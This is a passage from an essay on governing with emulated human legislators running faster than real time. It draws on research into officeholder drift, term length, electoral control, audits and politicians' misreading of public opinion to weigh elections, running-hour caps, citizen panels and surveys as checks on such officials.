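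Justice Harry Blackmun's votes shifted visibly to the left during his time on the Supreme Court. Richard Nixon appointed him in 1970, when he was 61, and at first he voted so often with his childhood friend, Chief Justice Warren Burger, that the press called them the "Minnesota Twins". By the time Burger retired in 1986, Blackmun was siding more often with William Brennan, the Court's leading liberal. This fits poorly with Brutus's expectation that officials would absorb the outlook of the company they kept, because Blackmun moved away from his closest friend on the Court, though he may have moved towards other colleagues.

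Blackmun dissented in 1972 when the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty laws then in force (*Furman v. Georgia*). He wrote that he abhorred executions, but that the decision belonged to legislatures. Four years later he voted to uphold Georgia's new law. In February 1994, months before he retired at 85, he wrote in *Callins v. Collins* that he would no longer take part in trying to make the system work, because two decades of new procedures had failed to make it fair. His distaste for executions lasted all 22 years, but his belief that courts could make the death penalty fair changed, and with it his view of what a judge ought to do. A scale built from his votes would show a large swing to the left, while a ranking of his values might have shown no change.

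Byrd and Blackmun attract attention because they changed, so they are not a representative sample. But their cases suggest why the studies disagree. The evidence for stability is strongest for basic values and for a politician's general position between left and right. People more often change what they conclude from those values about a particular question after years of working on it, and those conclusions affect a legislator's constituents.

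### Conduct

Long service could also change how officials behave without changing what they believe. Coviello and Gagliarducci, in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, tested this on Italian mayors, whose towns must put public works out to tender. The study covers 28,058 auctions between 2000 and 2005 in 3,878 towns and cities.

The two economists compared towns where the sitting mayor had narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor had narrowly lost. Chance decides much of a very close race, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be alike. Comparing long-serving mayors with new ones would mislead, since a mayor who does favours for local builders may win elections because of those favours.

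An extra term for the same mayor cut the number of bidders by about 11 percent. Firms bid by offering a discount on a fixed maximum price, and the winning discount shrank by 5.7 percent. This cost the town little, about €3,400 on an average contract of €540,000, or 0.6 percent. The effect on who won was larger, with local firms becoming 5 percent more likely to win and repeated awards to the same firm rising by about a quarter.

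Coviello and Gagliarducci then checked the result against a 1993 reform that limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms already served. A mayor who took office just before the reform could therefore stay one term longer than one who took office just after it. This comparison gave similar results. It also helped to separate the effect of years already served from the effect of being unable to run again, because some mayors reached the limit in their second term and others in their third or later.

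Experienced mayors do not seem to have been paying more for better work. Projects under longer-serving mayors finished later, and prices also rose for standardised goods, whose quality varies little. The economists think a more likely explanation for the higher prices is that mayors and contractors need time to build cosy relationships. Newly elected mayors were more likely to replace the official who supervised the auctions, which may break up some of these relationships.

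So the Anti-Federalists' worry about what Federal Farmer called "pernicious connections" has some support, at least for mayors who award contracts. Multiplying these effects by ten for a copy that serves the equivalent of ten four-year terms would be rash, because only 437 of the 5,481 mayoral terms in the data were a mayor's third or later. The study also doesn't cover legislators, who seldom award contracts themselves.

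### What carries over to the legislator's copy

Human officeholders differ from the copy in four main ways, and each difference biases the human record in some direction.

**Ageing.** Byrd ended his career at 92 and Blackmun at 85. The copy would escape whatever failing health did to them, so on this point the human record probably overestimates its drift. In the British study, politicians' values seem to settle in their early thirties, long before old age could have much effect. This makes it less likely that ageing keeps old politicians loyal to old ideas, and that a copy that doesn't age would be freer to change its values. The correction for ageing is likely to be small.

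**Going home.** Everyone in these studies lived among the people they governed. Members of Congress and the Commons went back to their districts, and even justices had neighbours, families and doctors. Brutus feared that senators would stay away for six years, which modern legislators, who can travel home easily, have never done. The copy comes much closer to that. Madison's point that lawmakers live under their own laws also applies less to a copy, which has no use for a hospital or a bus, though it will care about electricity prices. The human record therefore underestimates drift from isolation, perhaps by a lot, because it includes no officials who were really cut off.

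Over 40 years, a human politician and the voters live through the same wars, recessions and changes of fashion, so many of their views change together, and shared change is not drift from constituents. Suppose technicians had copied Byrd in 1964 and run the copy at 10x for a four-year term. If it had changed its mind about segregation at the same rate per year lived, it would have finished in 1968 with the views Byrd held in 2004. Most people today would say the copy had improved, but it would have been 36 years ahead of the people it represented. By this measure, the human record badly underestimates the gap between a fast official and its voters.

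However, Byrd changed his mind during decades in which the country changed around him, and a copy that received only four years of news might never have done so. Relationships also take time from both parties. A human lobbyist would have just four years to win over the copy, so applying the Italian results to each year of the copy's life would overestimate the effect of human favour-seekers. But an emulated lobbyist running at 10x would have the full 40 years.

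**Elections.** Voters can remove a member who strays too far, so members who last for decades are a filtered group. If Byrd had drifted badly from West Virginia's voters, he would probably have lost one of his nine Senate elections and would not appear in a study of long careers. Records of long-serving legislators therefore underestimate the drift of a copy that faces no vote for 40 subjective years. The underestimate is larger still because the prospect of an election restrains members who want to keep their seats. The justices faced no elections, so they are probably the better guide, even though their scores exaggerate movement. Judging by their record, a copy that started its term as the voters' choice would probably hold noticeably different positions well before the end of its first calendar year.

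## Choosing the speed, the term and the elections

If the 10x legislator will probably hold different positions within a year of taking office, its voters may want to judge it well before four years are up. Whoever writes the rules can require more frequent elections, slow the copy down, or find a cheaper way than an election to check on it. The choice depends partly on how elections influence officials, which economists have studied with formal models since the 1970s.

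### Why a distant election restrains less

Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, imagines an official who cares mainly about income. The official can overpay government contractors and get some of the money back, perhaps as campaign contributions or the promise of a job, and so has a reason to spend more than voters want. Voters respond by re-electing only an official who keeps spending under a limit. If they set the limit too low, the official does better by taking as much as possible in this term and leaving. They therefore have to let the official keep some of this extra income, and the least they can allow is

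allowed income = *M* × (1 − *e*^(−*rT*)) + (*w* − *p*) × *e*^(−*rT*)

Here *M* is the most the official could take in a year, *T* is the number of years between elections, and *r* is the yearly rate at which the official discounts the future. The last part compares *w*, earnings outside politics, with *p*, the official's salary, and disappears if they are equal.

Suppose the official discounts the future at 3 percent a year. An election 4 years off keeps about 89 percent of its weight for a human official, but the 10x copy experiences that wait as 40 years, which leaves about 30 percent. Voters would have to let the human keep about 11 percent of *M* and the copy about 70 percent. A longer term increases the gains from both the current term and another one, so the loss of control comes entirely from the delay.

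This assumes that the copy discounts the future by subjective time. If it cared only about money in the bank, it would earn four years of interest in a four-year term, and its term would be no worse than a human's. But impatience presumably depends on subjective time. The discount rate is also a guess, because a mind that doesn't expect to age may be unusually patient. At 1 percent per subjective year, an election 40 subjective years away would keep about two-thirds of its weight.

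*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn 1986) drops the assumption that voters can see what the official does. Voters see only results, which depend on both effort and luck. They set a target for those results, and the official, who knows how favourable conditions are, either works just hard enough to meet it or does nothing. Voters can set a higher target when the office is worth more and when the official discounts the future less. In the simplest version of the model, with a discount rate of 3 percent a year, voters can demand less than a third as much with a 40-year term as with a four-year term.

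Ferejohn also found that voters can lose control of an official when they disagree about who should benefit. If each votes only on personal gain, the official needs to satisfy only the majority that is easiest to satisfy, and voters outside it lower their demands until nobody is asking for anything. Voters keep control if they judge the official on overall results. A copy that has ten days to plan for every day the voters have would be well placed to exploit their divisions.

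Later work suggests that an official's long record can weaken control. Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos (2021) find that under the voters' best strategy, first-term politicians work hardest and are among the easiest to defeat, because a good record builds goodwill that protects them later. Gieczewski and Li, in *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control*, correct Ferejohn's solution and show that voters do better with targets that become more lenient over time. Both strategies suit an official who might be lazy or greedy, but they would be dangerous with a drifting copy, because voters would check it least closely in its later decades, when it had probably drifted furthest.

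These models cover only part of the problem, because a copy can sincerely change its mind about prison sentences without being lazy or greedy. Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, contrasts two accounts of what elections do. In the first, they threaten politicians with punishment. In the second, they let voters choose someone who already shares their views and will act on them unprompted, so term length should matter little. The second account depends on that person's views lasting until the next election, and the views of a 10x copy may not last that long.

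### What lotteries and audits show

When Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, it elected all 254 deputies at once, and a lottery then decided which of them would serve two years and which four. Dal Bó and Rossi (2011), in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, used this lottery and a similar one in the Senate in 2001 to study how term length affects effort, and found that legislators with longer terms worked harder. On an index of effort that included attendance and bills introduced, members with longer terms scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the lower house and 0.46 higher in the Senate, according to J-PAL's summary of the study, *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*. Four-year deputies also got nearly twice as many of their bills passed.

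Campaigning doesn't seem to explain the difference. Senators with six-year terms did more than those with four-year terms during the first two years, when neither group was campaigning. The effect was larger among members with competitive seats, who could not count on a second term. The researchers conclude that legislators work harder when they expect to still be in office when the results arrive.

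Titiunik studied similar lotteries in Arkansas, Illinois and Texas, where state senators draw two- or four-year terms after redistricting. Senators with two-year terms voted no closer to their districts' leanings than those with four-year terms. In Arkansas the two-year group introduced about 21 bills each, against 31 for the four-year group, and in Texas they missed roughly twice as many votes. In Illinois they raised $238,800 on average in the last six months before the election, while the four-year group raised $102,400. The samples were too small to detect modest effects. Titiunik also warns that giving longer terms to a few members may not have the same effect as giving them to a whole chamber.

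Frequent elections may cost taxpayers money too. Many US states moved their governors from two-year to four-year terms during the twentieth century. *Fiscal policy and politicians' term length* (Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin, 2025) estimates that the longer terms cut state spending and revenue by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP, mainly in states where the governor expected a close race.

This evidence counts against two-year terms, at least for humans. But the longest term in any of these comparisons was six years, so they offer little reassurance about a term that lasts 40 years for the official.

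The case for regular elections is stronger where officials handle money. Since 1997, Brazil's constitution has allowed mayors to serve two terms in a row. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) uses federal audits of town spending to compare first-term mayors, who could run again, with second-term mayors, who could not. First-term mayors misappropriated 27 percent less. The difference held among mayors with the same amount of political experience, so years in office alone do not explain it. The two groups did not differ in minor violations that voters would hardly notice.

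Fouirnaies and Hall (2021), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, object that studies like this compare different people, because mayors who have won twice may differ from mayors who have won once. Their study of US state legislatures, which covers 780,000 bills and about 6,000 legislators, avoids this problem by following the same legislators into the last term the law allows them. Once they could not run again, legislators sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes. Their left-right positions did not systematically change. Titiunik and Feher (2018), in *Legislative behaviour absent re-election incentives*, found no effect even on effort among Arkansas senators whom a lottery had barred from running again, though that sample was small.

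If legislators' opinions don't shift when they can no longer be re-elected, the prospect of re-election probably won't keep a copy's opinions from drifting either. Elections would then limit drift mainly by letting voters replace a copy that has drifted, so the rules need to account for how far a copy can drift before the next election.

### Elections on the copy's clock

One answer is to count the term in subjective years. The table shows what happens if voters judge an official every two subjective years, the length of a US House term.

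| Speed | Calendar time between elections | Elections in four calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 2 years | 2 |
| 10x | 73 days | 20 |
| 100x | 7.3 days | 200 |
| 1,000x | 17.5 hours | 2,000 |

If each election takes a voter half an hour, electing the 10x legislator takes each voter ten hours over four years. Electing a 1,000x legislator would take each voter 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work.

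Barro's model weighs this cost against the gain in control. If elections cost nothing, he would have voters review the official continuously. When each election costs *c*, the best interval *T* satisfies

*e*^(*rT*) = 1 + √(*rc* / *D*)

where *D* is the difference between the most the official could take in a year and the amount that goes with the level of spending voters want. With rough figures for American state and local government, including a discount rate of 5 percent and a cost of $5 per voter per election, Barro arrived at two to three years.

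The same formula works for a copy. If the copy discounts the future by lived time, a 10x copy's rate is 50 percent per calendar year, and the best interval between elections falls to seven to ten months, or six to eight years of the copy's life. At 1,000x the interval is 11 to 13 days, which is more than 30 subjective years. The interval shrinks proportionally less than the speed rises because an election takes the same amount of a human voter's time however fast the candidate lives. These numbers depend on Barro's guesses about how much officials can take, and they don't account for drift. Even so, they suggest that a 10x legislator should face its human voters roughly every nine months, and that no practical schedule of ordinary elections can control a 1,000x one.

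Campaigns would also take up much of the copy's term. A six-week campaign lasts almost 14 months for the 10x legislator, more than half of a two-year subjective term. The copy could campaign at human speed, but then it would run no faster than an ordinary politician for six of every ten or so calendar weeks.

Most laws also take calendar time to produce results. With an election every 73 days, if the legislator gets money for a hospital that takes four years to build, it faces 20 elections before the first patient arrives. Bonfiglioli and Gancia, in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, show in a model that politicians seeking re-election underinvest in costly policies that pay off later, because voters can't yet see the benefit. Such frequent elections would make this worse and leave voters with little to judge except speeches.

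Gersbach, Jackson and Tejada, in *The Optimal Length of Political Terms*, also account for the burden on everyone of adjusting to new policies when the party in office changes. In their model, both voters' views and the incumbent's general appeal shift over time. Running a copy fast would change its appeal much more than voters' views, which favours shorter terms. But frequent votes in a closely divided district could reverse a policy several times a year.

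### Judging forty years of record

If a copy runs at ten times human speed, voters have to judge 40 years of its work after living through a four-year term. If the rest of the chamber runs at human speed, the copy's voting record will be no longer than a colleague's, but it may have ten times as many speeches, amendments and meetings with lobbyists. A conscientious voter who spends three hours reading about a candidate can give 45 minutes to each year of a human official's term, but only four and a half minutes to each year of the copy's work.

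Titiunik notes that researchers commonly assume, with some evidence, that voters give most weight to recent events. If voters mainly remember the last six calendar months, they will judge the copy on its last five subjective years and largely ignore the first 35. A copy that had spent those 35 years doing favours for the computing centres could be careful for the last five and keep its seat.

Published audits help. Brazil's government chose towns for audit at random, and *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2006) compared towns audited before an election with towns audited after it. Releasing the findings before the vote significantly affected whether voters re-elected mayors found to be corrupt. In the later study, mayors who could run again and mayors who could not behaved much alike in towns with local media or a public prosecutor. This suggests that outside scrutiny can do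 part of the job of an election, which would be useful for an official whom voters can't judge often. But misused money is easier to audit than a change of values, which may leave no evidence such as a false invoice.

### Running the copy less

The simplest way to shorten the copy's subjective term is to slow the copy down. At 3x, four calendar years last 12 subjective years, and the next election keeps about 70 percent of its weight at a discount rate of 3 percent per subjective year. But the copy loses reading time, which was the reason for running it fast. If lobbyists' emulations run at 10x, they will also have more than three days to prepare for each of the copy's days, and the legislator will have good grounds to ask for more speed. A speed limit would therefore have to cover the people who deal with the copy as well, and somebody trustworthy would have to meter the computers.

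A second option is to keep the speed but run the copy only when the legislature has business. Suppose it sits 150 days a year, and the copy runs at 10x for eight hours on each of those days and is paused the rest of the time. The copy gets 80 subjective hours per sitting day, enough to sleep and still read every amendment, and lives only about five and a half years over the whole term. It does not drift while paused, and it does not have to wait ten subjective days for the next day's news. But it loses time for slow reflection between sessions and most of its life outside work.

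The weak point is the definition of business, because a legislator can always find another report to read and a committee chair can always call an emergency. Without a limit on total hours, running time will probably creep back towards the full 40 years. A fixed cap on subjective hours per calendar year would prevent this, provided the legislature cannot vote to raise it.

Rule-writers could also cap the total subjective time an official serves. Under a limit of 12 subjective years, the 10x legislator would leave office after just over 14 calendar months. Its successor could be another person or, if the rules allow resets, a fresh copy of the same one. This is the old proposal for rotation in office, measured in the official's subjective time, and American experience with term limits shows some of its drawbacks.

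Barro argued against tenure limits because an official in a final term has nothing to lose. As a possible remedy, he suggested a pension that depends on good conduct in that term, an idea he took from work on law enforcement. *Fouirnaies and Hall* gives the most direct evidence that effort falls in a final term. *Report on Term-Limits* cites research that found US governors in later terms tend to be more competent, so a term limit also removes people just as they have become good at the job.

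*The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) reports a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 US states. Term limits had almost no effect on the types of people elected. But members under term limits paid less attention to their own districts and more to other concerns, a change the researchers call a "Burkean shift" after Edmund Burke, who held that a representative owes voters independent judgement. Governors and the bureaucracy also gained power over legislation. The Burkean shift counts against a cap meant to keep the copy close to its constituents. The gains by governors and the bureaucracy suggest that if the legislator must leave after 14 months while its emulated staff stay for decades, the staff may end up running the office, and their drift will then matter more than the legislator's.

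### Checking the copy without a full election

Recall on a trigger leaves the copy alone until, for example, voters file a petition or a test shows too much change since the election. It takes almost no work in quiet times, but an official who knows the trigger will do just enough to avoid it, like the official in Ferejohn's model. Examiners also need to compare the copy with the version saved on election day, because if they compare it with its position three months earlier, it could drift a long way in small steps without setting off a recall. Partisan opponents may start a recall for reasons unrelated to drift. A recall that takes 60 days to organise also gives the 10x legislator about 20 more months of its own time in power, knowing that it may lose office. The rules should slow it down or pause it once a recall begins.

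Random panels of voters come closer to Barro's continuous review. Every 73 days, officials could draw 1,000 voters by lot, give them a day of evidence from supporters and critics, and ask whether the legislator should stay. In a district with 500,000 voters, 20 panels would take 160,000 hours of voters' time, while 20 full elections at half an hour per voter would take five million.

A sample of 1,000 gives a result within about 3 percentage points of the whole electorate's view, 19 times out of 20, but the risk of a wrong decision grows when panels are repeated. Suppose 52 percent of voters support the copy. Each panel has about a 10 percent chance of voting against it by chance, and over 20 panels the probability that at least one does so is almost 90 percent. If the rules instead remove the copy only when a panel's support falls below 45 percent, a copy with 52 percent support is very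 unlikely to be removed. However, one with 47 percent support will usually survive any single panel, even though most voters want it gone. A sensible compromise would be for a panel result below 45 percent to trigger a full election, in which all voters decide whether to remove the copy.

Panels can also fail in ordinary ways. People who agree to serve may differ from people who refuse, and the 3-point figure does not include this difference. If the copy learns who the panellists are, it has ten days for every one of theirs to work out how to persuade them individually. After hearing a day of evidence, the panel may also reach a conclusion that voters who heard none of it do not accept.

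At 1,000x even panels become hard to run, because a new one would have to finish every 17.5 hours. Voters could instead send emulations of themselves to follow the official at its own speed. A thousand of them would need about a thousand times the official's computing power. They could read the whole record and object within what feels to the official like days. But they would also drift. After decades among fast emulations, they might approve of the official because they had drifted the same way, and their approval would falsely reassure human voters. Replacing them with fresh copies every subjective year or two would limit this, though each new group would have to learn the record from the beginning. Few voters would volunteer while scanning destroys the brain.

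Of these options, a budget of running hours seems to achieve the most for the least trouble, at least at 10x. If a copy lives five and a half years between elections, its term is within the range that humans already serve. Panels would be more useful for offices that can't be paused, such as one that oversees emergency services.

### The original or a fresh copy as challenger

An election disciplines an official only if voters have someone else to choose. An emulated representative's challenger could be a fresh copy from the day of the scan, exactly the person voters chose four years earlier, without the 40 years the incumbent has experienced since. Voters could ask the fresh copy what the representative used to think instead of having to reconstruct it. Both copies last saw the district on the day of the scan, but that was yesterday for the fresh copy and 40 years ago for the incumbent.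 The incumbent's advantage is its experience, and in a debate voters could hear whether that experience had taught it something or only changed whom it listened to.

The original would be a better challenger in one way, because she has lived through the same four years as her voters and knows that the hospital has closed. She may also have changed her mind about a few things, may not want the job, and will have no special knowledge of tax law.

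The danger in both cases follows from Ferejohn's model, in which voters have less control over an official that has less to lose from defeat. In the simplest version, with a four-year term, voters can demand about a third less of an official that always returns once its successor fails than of one whose defeat is final. An incumbent that sees its fresh copy as itself, or is glad to see its original win, may hardly mind losing. The original and the copy might even agree to take turns. That would weaken the threat of defeat that keeps officials working, though voters could still replace a copy that had drifted. The remedy is to let the original or a fresh copy stand alongside ordinary rivals, never as the only alternative.

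### When the voters are fast too

So far the constituents have been humans. If some are emulations running at 10x, they also live 40 subjective years between elections, and the official may be no more of a stranger to them than a human politician is to a human voter. They will still want elections more often, and holding one every four subjective years would mean voting every 146 calendar days.

Hanson proposes weighting votes by speed. A law that lasts four calendar years governs 40 years of a 10x voter's life, so on this view that voter has ten times a human's stake and should get ten votes. A 1,000x voter would get 1,000. Officials would have to meter each voter's speed over the whole term, because otherwise voters could speed up just for polling day.

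The main objection appears in *Ideas wanted*, a Less Wrong forum discussion that began with a call for ideas from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. One participant asked whether an emulation running at 10x should get ten times the voting power, since a four-year government would last 40 years for it. Another replied that if emulations can buy speed, this "approximately means 'more power to rich people'". If running costs rise in proportion to speed, as Hanson expects, each extra vote would have a fairly steady price. The first participant answered that there are cheaper ways to turn money into political influence. Even if that is true, it is a weak defence, since most democracies try to restrict those ways too.

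The objection gets stronger as speeds rise. A thousand emulations at 1,000x would have as many votes as a million humans, and if they paid for their speed from business with the government, they could vote for more of that business. If each running emulation had one vote instead, anyone could gain votes by making copies just before an election. Another participant suggested dividing a person's voting power among all their copies, so that copying would never create votes. Someone objected that emulations would then have a reason to avoid growing different from each other, although the rule would stop people from multiplying before an election and merging afterwards.

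A more radical suggestion in the same thread was to build the representative from its constituents' memories. Each voter would contribute some, such as memories of losing a child or living on very little money, and technicians would combine them into one mind, merging duplicates so that a person with many copies gained no extra influence. Nobody knows how to merge memories like this. If it worked, the representative would begin its term knowing its constituents unusually well, but it would then drift like any other copy.

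If one official served both humans and fast emulations, the two groups would experience very different lengths of time between elections, so no single term would suit both. Electing separate representatives on separate calendars would solve the timing problem, but someone would still have to decide how many seats each group gets, which again raises the question of how much a fast voter should count.

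## Keeping the official in touch with its constituents

Between elections, the copy still has to know what its voters want. Running at 10x human speed, it has plenty of time to read about its district, but little happens there during each day it experiences.

### Little news and a long memory

For every ten years the copy experiences, its district goes through one winter and one town budget. A monthly poll reaches it every ten months of its own time. If 40 letters arrive on Monday, it has ten days to answer them before Tuesday's post, so it can know its mail better than any human legislator.

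A month-old poll is as current for the copy as for a human colleague, because the voters have had only a month to change their minds. But the copy has experienced ten months in which to half-forget the figures, reinterpret them, and listen to fast colleagues who have seen nothing newer. Halfway through the term, much of its picture of the district will consist of memories that are 20 years old by its own clock, and guesses based on them.

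### How well human politicians know their voters

Politicians who live among their voters set a low standard for knowing what those voters think. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 American politicians in 2012 and 2014. In 2014, they asked state legislators and candidates what percentage of people in their districts would agree with various policies, and compared the answers with a survey of 56,200 citizens. In the average district, 84 percent supported background checks for all gun sales, but the politicians' average guess was 48 percent. For a ban on assault rifles, support was 57 percent and the average guess was 39 percent. Politicians in both parties, especially Republicans, thought voters were more conservative than they actually were. The results were nearly the same for incumbents alone, so holding office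 had not corrected the error.

The politicians knew roughly how opinion in their own district differed from opinion in others, but nearly all of them misjudged it in the same direction. Such errors do not cancel out across a legislature. A chamber of fast-running officials who all relied on old memories and each other's company could make a similar shared mistake.

Politicians outside the United States also misjudge public opinion. For *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Those who estimated national or regional support for eight policies missed by 17.6 percentage points on average. Ordinary citizens missed by 20.9 points, and random guesses would have missed by about 30. The politicians were wrong about which side had the majority 29 percent of the time, mostly on issues where at least 60 percent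 of citizens agreed. They were no better at estimating the views of their own party's voters.

Researchers disagree about why politicians think their constituents are more conservative than they are. Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians hear from an unrepresentative set of people. In 2008, Republicans were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office, and they were especially likely to contact politicians of their own party. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer point out in *Beyond the mean* (2026) that later research has not supported this explanation, and that the same bias appears in countries with very different institutions.

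Their own experiment suggests that part of the error comes from how politicians think about voters. They asked 788 Canadian municipal politicians to place their average constituent on a left–right scale from 0 to 10, and to spread 20 tokens along the scale, each standing for 5 percent of residents. The single guess was 0.67 points too conservative on average, while the mean of the tokens was only 0.19 points too conservative. Politicians tended to place their first tokens near their own position, then relied on it less and added too many conservatives. These two tendencies roughly cancelled out for left-wing politicians and reinforced each other for right-wing ones.

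This habit of starting from oneself is especially dangerous for a copy that drifts. If 25 years on the justice committee have convinced it that long prison sentences work, the first voters it thinks of will probably be those who agree. Its picture of the district would then shift with its own opinions, and it might sincerely believe it still spoke for the people who elected it.

### What happens when someone tells them

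*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) describes an experiment in New Mexico. Before a special session of the state legislature in the summer of 2008, the researchers surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals. They then picked half the legislators at random and sent each one the results from their own district. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with opinion in their districts. Because they were chosen at random, the difference can be attributed to the information. Butler and Nickerson concluded that legislators want to follow public opinion more closely than they manage to on their own.

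Their result is encouraging for the copy, since a report costs little and the copy has time to study it. But the New Mexico legislators faced an election that November, while the copy might read a similar report with 30 years of its own life left before the next vote. The experiment also covered only spending in a single session, and a legislator with firm views on abortion or prisons may be harder to move.

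Information may not spread from one legislator to another, either. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2014) reanalysed the experiment and estimated that its total effect was twice as large as first reported, because legislators seemed to have shared what they learned. In 2016 Coppock corrected a coding error that had treated all legislators as equally close ideologically, and the corrected results gave too little evidence to conclude that the information had spread. The rules should therefore require that each fast official get its own district's results.

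Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or one poll, changed how legislators voted. A badly informed official is therefore easy to manipulate. They also describe a conservative group that planned, in a 2009 strategy memo, to "pack the hall" at a representative's public meeting. A copy that hears from the district once every ten days, and then has ten days to think about what it heard, could be especially vulnerable to such a campaign.

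### Standing surveys and panels

Regular surveys are the cheapest remedy. A random sample of 100 voters would typically miss the true level of support for a policy by about 4 percentage points, less than a quarter of the average error that Walgrave and colleagues found. Refusals make real surveys somewhat less accurate. An independent office should run the surveys, since an official that writes its own questions can usually get the answers it wants. Voters should also be able to add questions, because the copy will not think to ask about a problem that arose after its scan.

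Surveying a standing panel of the same people repeatedly measures change better than surveying different people each time. Suppose support for a policy falls by 3 points in a year. If officials survey a different 1,000 people each time, the estimated change has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so they could easily miss the fall. If they survey the same 1,000 people, and the correlation between their answers in the two surveys is 0.8, the margin shrinks to about 2 points. Here the panel informs the copy but doesn't vote on whether it stays. Panel members may become less typical as they pay more attention to politics, so officials should replace some of them every year.

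The token exercise could make the surveys more useful. Before opening each report, the copy would use the tokens to estimate the district's views, then compare its estimate with the report. Dias and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the improvement carried over to single guesses that politicians made after placing the tokens, which suggests that the exercise made them think harder. They did not test whether the benefit lasts, so the copy should repeat the exercise.

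### Periods at human speed

The copy can read letters and watch recordings at its own speed. It has to slow down only when a human must answer, as in a meeting or an afternoon talking to patients by video in a hospital waiting room. Each hour of this costs the copy nine subjective hours that it could have used for other work. If it spends a share *f* of its experience at human speed and the rest at speed *s*, a term of *T* calendar years lasts

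subjective term = *T* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *s*)

Suppose the rules require the 10x legislator to spend a tenth of its experience at human speed. The formula gives 4 / 0.19, or about 21 subjective years instead of 40. The legislator spends 2.1 of those years at human speed, which takes 2.1 of the four calendar years. The other 19 subjective years fit into the remaining 1.9.

| Share of the copy's experience at human speed | Calendar time at human speed | Subjective length of a four-year term |
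|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40 years |
| 2% | 8 months | 34 years |
| 5% | 1.4 years | 28 years |
| 10% | 2.1 years | 21 years |
| 20% | 2.9 years | 14 years |

Under a 10 percent rule, the copy would spend about 3.7 days of each calendar week at human speed and 3.3 days at 10x. It would experience 33 days of fast work between visits, like a human legislator who went home for a long weekend every five weeks. A lighter rule of one calendar day a week at human speed would leave it 35 subjective years, but 60 subjective days would pass between visits.

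The shorter life also limits drift. Cutting the term from 40 years to 21 reduces typical drift by about a quarter if the copy's views wander at random, and by about half if they move steadily in one direction. Running the copy at a constant 5.3x would shorten its life just as much, but the copy would spend no time among the voters.

Requiring an official to spend a tenth of its experience at human speed removes almost all the benefit of running at higher speeds. Under this rule, an official cannot live more than 40 years in a four-year term, however fast it runs. A 1,000x official would spend 99 percent of the term at human speed. Rule-writers could require a much smaller share, but then the official would barely know the people it met.

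Contact with voters is much easier to fit in under the budget of running hours described earlier, which pauses the copy whenever the legislature is not sitting. The copy could meet voters for eight hours a day on 50 of the days when it would otherwise be paused. This would add only about two months to a subjective term of five and a half years and take no time from legislative work.

Yet spending time at human speed does not guarantee an accurate picture of voters. The politicians whom Walgrave and colleagues interviewed all lived at human speed, and their estimates of public opinion were still off by nearly 18 points. Surveys are a better way to find out how many voters want something. Meetings could show the copy why they want it and what an ordinary day in the district involves. They could also give the copy friends outside the circle of fast emulations, which might protect its loyalties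 as well as its knowledge, though nobody has tested this.

The rules should make the meetings compulsory. According to the University of Antwerp's *How accurate are politicians’ estimations of public opinion?*, politicians who believe more strongly that voters watch them and will judge them when they vote meet ordinary citizens more often and spend more time gathering public opinion. With an election 40 years away by its own clock, the copy may feel little need to do either. When the copy slows down to meet constituents, its emulated staff should slow down too, since otherwise a four-day visit would give them 40 days to run the office without it.

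### Regular conversation with the original

The original official shares all the copy's memories up to the scan and has lived among the voters since. She can tell the copy, for example, that the new clinic is about as crowded as the old one was the winter their mother was ill, and it will know what she means. She can also guess what the copy has missed without knowing it.

Talking for two hours a week at human speed would take up about five months of the copy's 40 years, but the copy would wait almost ten weeks of its own time between conversations. The original may find the copy harder to talk to over time, because by the second calendar year it will have more than ten years of experiences that she does not share.

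She is also only one person, and perhaps a retired politician with mostly political friends. Her guesses about majority opinion would probably be no better than those of the politicians in the surveys. Because she and the copy started with the same opinions, they may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either is right. Lobbyists who could not reach the copy would have a reason to befriend her. Publishing a note of what she and the copy discussed would help, as would adding a few randomly chosen voters to the conversation.

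### Contributed memories

The Less Wrong proposal to build a representative from its voters' memories is a response to the complaint that rulers share few experiences with the people they rule. A survey might show that 30 percent of the district struggles to pay rent, but an official who remembered opening an eviction notice would understand this differently. If technicians could add memories to a mind already running, voters could also contribute new ones every year, so that the copy would remember recent local events such as a hospital closing.

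Even if technicians could do all this, merging similar memories would discard information about how common an experience is. A thousand evictions might leave the representative with much the same memory as one. Memories also don't settle policy questions, since two tenants who remember similar evictions may disagree about rent control.

Whoever chose which memories to add to the copy could steer it. A committee that wanted longer prison sentences could select memories from victims of crime and leave out those of prisoners' children, and the copy would experience the result as its own conscience. Adding memories would also cause drift, and more vivid memories might change the copy more. Recorded testimony seems safer, because the copy would know that the experience belonged to someone else. If 1,000 voters each recorded an hour a year, the copy could hear them all in about 125 eight-hour working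 days, out of the more than 2,000 it has in a calendar year.

### When the voters or the original change their minds

Suppose support in the district for a new dam falls from 60 percent to 40 percent during the term. The rules can require the copy to know this without requiring it to change its vote. Walgrave and colleagues note that even politicians who vote against public opinion need to understand it, because they have to explain themselves. The survey office should keep a dated record of what it told the copy, so that voters at the next election could see whether the copy knowingly voted against their views or was never told that those views had changed.

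The original's changes of mind should count differently from the voters', because the voters did not elect her to give the copy instructions. If she turns against a dam after learning that it would flood a village, the copy should learn about the flooding too. If she is just tired of the argument, the copy has no reason to follow her. Her opinion matters most when she has a reason that surveys have missed.

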